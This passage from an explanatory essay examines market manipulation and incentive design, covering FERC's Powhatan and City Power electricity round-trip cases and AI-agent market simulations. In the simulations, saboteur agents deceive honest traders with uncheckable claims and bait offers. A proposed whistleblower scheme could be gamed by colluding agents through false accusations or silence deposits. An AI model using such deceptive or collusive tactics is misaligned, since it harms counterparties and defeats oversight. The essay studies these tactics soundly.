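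Mediation costs nothing to use and prevents cheating instead of punishing it afterwards. Ng and Shen then tried to break it with AI saboteurs, whose instructions they rewrote six times. The most effective saboteurs cited real trades and added claims nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also flooded honest agents with bait offers. These tactics reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%, to 1,350, but trade continued.

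The effect of that attack was not much larger than the possible noise. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, and their first set of saboteurs appeared to raise honest agents' gains by 14%. They also define a robust mechanism partly by comparing it with an unprotected market under the same attack, but they report these attacks only on the mediated market. The unprotected market kept working even with 16 scripted cheats, so the experiment tests how to improve a functioning market more than how to rescue a collapsed one.

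### Trading electricity in a circle

Designers cannot list every harmful strategy in advance, so some laws set a broad standard. After Enron's schemes in western electricity markets, Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) power to prohibit manipulation. FERC's Anti-Manipulation Rule of 2006 forbids any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" in wholesale electricity trading. FERC interprets fraud to include conduct intended to impair a "well-functioning market", even if no specific market rule forbids it.

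The best-known test involved PJM, which runs a wholesale electricity market across 13 states. Its participants could bet on how the price difference between two places would change from the day-ahead market to the day itself. A trader who bets on 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) from A to B pays the day-ahead difference, say $10 per MWh, and receives the difference on the day, say $14, for a gain of $400. The same bet from B to A loses $400, so the two bets cancel out.

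PJM's credit scheme made the pair of bets profitable. PJM collected more for electricity lost along the lines than those losses cost, and it shared out the surplus by volume. These bets counted toward a trader's share if the trader had paid to reserve transmission. With a credit of $1 per MWh and costs of 70 cents, the two bets together would earn $60 at almost no risk, and that money came out of other participants' shares.

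Houlian "Alan" Chen, who traded for his own funds and for Powhatan Energy Fund, noticed the credits in late 2009. FERC's *Petition for an Order Affirming the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's May 29* (2015) describes how he first paired bets between places whose prices usually moved together. After a price spike caused a large loss in May 2010, he switched to exact round trips. In about two months, these trades totaled 16.6 million MWh, over 10% of PJM's day-ahead transmission reservations, and earned about $10 million in credits.

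Powhatan and Chen argued that PJM's tariff, its official rulebook, allowed the trades and that they had used a loophole without lying to anyone. FERC replied that a trader can commit fraud without breaking a tariff, and that each half of a round trip falsely appeared to be a genuine bet. It ordered penalties of $29.8 million and the return of $4.7 million in profits.

No court ruled on whether Powhatan had broken the law. Chen and his funds settled in 2021 for $600,000 without admitting a violation, according to Sidley's *FERC v. Powhatan Energy Fund, LLC Saga Ends With Default Judgment*. Mondaq's *Powhatan Update Disgorgement but No Penalty in Chen Defendants Settlement* adds that he accepted a two-year trading ban. Powhatan went bankrupt, and in March 2023 FERC won a default judgment for the full $16.8 million penalty and $3.5 million in profits, which FERC had agreed to collect only through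 the bankruptcy.

Judged by the tariff alone, this was an incentive failure, since the tariff permitted the trades and other traders with the same goal found them too. The founder of City Power Marketing, another trading firm, worked out the round trip after seeing rivals reserve unusual amounts of transmission. He later complained that "pigs" were making the game harder.

### Whether traders had fair notice

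A broad standard leaves traders to guess which profitable, permitted actions a regulator will later call fraud. City Power made this objection in its own case, pointing out that in 2008 FERC had foreseen that such credits could tempt people to trade just to collect them, yet had not warned that it would treat this as fraud.

Judge Bates rejected the objection in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. City Power Marketing, LLC* (Bates, 2016), assuming for the purposes of the ruling that FERC's allegations were true. He held that a rule against fraud need not list every fraud, and that a reasonable trader would have recognised these as sham trades. City Power's founder had written that the trades felt "sleazy". Bates also narrowed the standard by holding that harm to a well-functioning market isn't enough without deception. City Power said it had disclosed every detail when it placed its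 bids, but Bates answered that a computerised system accepting hundreds of bids a day could not be expected to detect that some cancelled out.

Bates acknowledged that FERC had created the bad incentive. The agency had originally refused to give virtual traders the credit, then partly reversed its decision after they complained. A narrow rule change, such as ignoring bets that cancelled exactly, would have stopped the round trips but not City Power's other trades, which ran between two points with identical prices. That is the practical argument for a broad standard, but withdrawing the credit from virtual trades would have removed the incentive without requiring anyone to judge a trader's purpose.

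The reply to the fair-notice objection is persuasive when a trade's only purpose is to collect a payment, but much less so when the conduct also has real value. For example, a doctor who inserts a balloon pump may be both providing good treatment and moving the patient up the transplant list.

Whether the rule deters manipulation depends on the same condition, *pS* ≥ Δπ. FERC had calculated the unjust profits of Chen's two funds at about $1.25 million, so the settlement recovered less than half, though he also faced the ban and years of litigation. Coaltrain, another firm FERC accused of manipulation, paid $4 million in disgorgement in 2022 and no civil penalty (Pantano and Goldberg, 2022, *Coaltrain Settles with FERC, $4 Million in Disgorgement with No Civil Penalty*). FERC has continued to use the standard, including in a December 2024 case in which it sought nearly $1 billion, according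 to the Troutman Energy Report.

### New failures and the limits of small trials

Changing payoffs can create new ways to profit. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding AI agents that report collusion and fining the agents they identify. They recognise that an agent might accuse innocent rivals, or collude first and collect the reward afterwards. Colluders could also demand deposits from one another to guarantee silence. Liu and colleagues respond with a deposit that false accusers forfeit and a system for anonymous reports, which make abuse less rewarding but give agents more rules to work around.

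Commitments can also harm the people they bind. FRAIL's bank can survive if depositors stay, so locking in their money helps them. If the bank were unsound, the same lock would keep them from withdrawing their money as the bank failed.

The simulations also make enforcement unusually easy. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' program monitored every firm's output and imposed its first sanction around the fifth round, while the Powhatan case took more than 12 years from referral to judgment. The simulated market had only two firms. All the agents within each FRAIL run used the same model, as did the honest agents in Ng and Shen's market. None of the experiments gave participants months to search for weaknesses. The finding that enforceable changes usually work better than warnings is more likely to hold beyond the simulations than the size of any reduction.

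Batch auctions on stock exchanges and block rewards that fall with delay would change payoffs in systems whose failures are already well understood. An operator could first test such a change on randomly chosen products and compare them with the rest, much as Gneezy and Rustichini introduced fines at only some of the day-care centres they studied.
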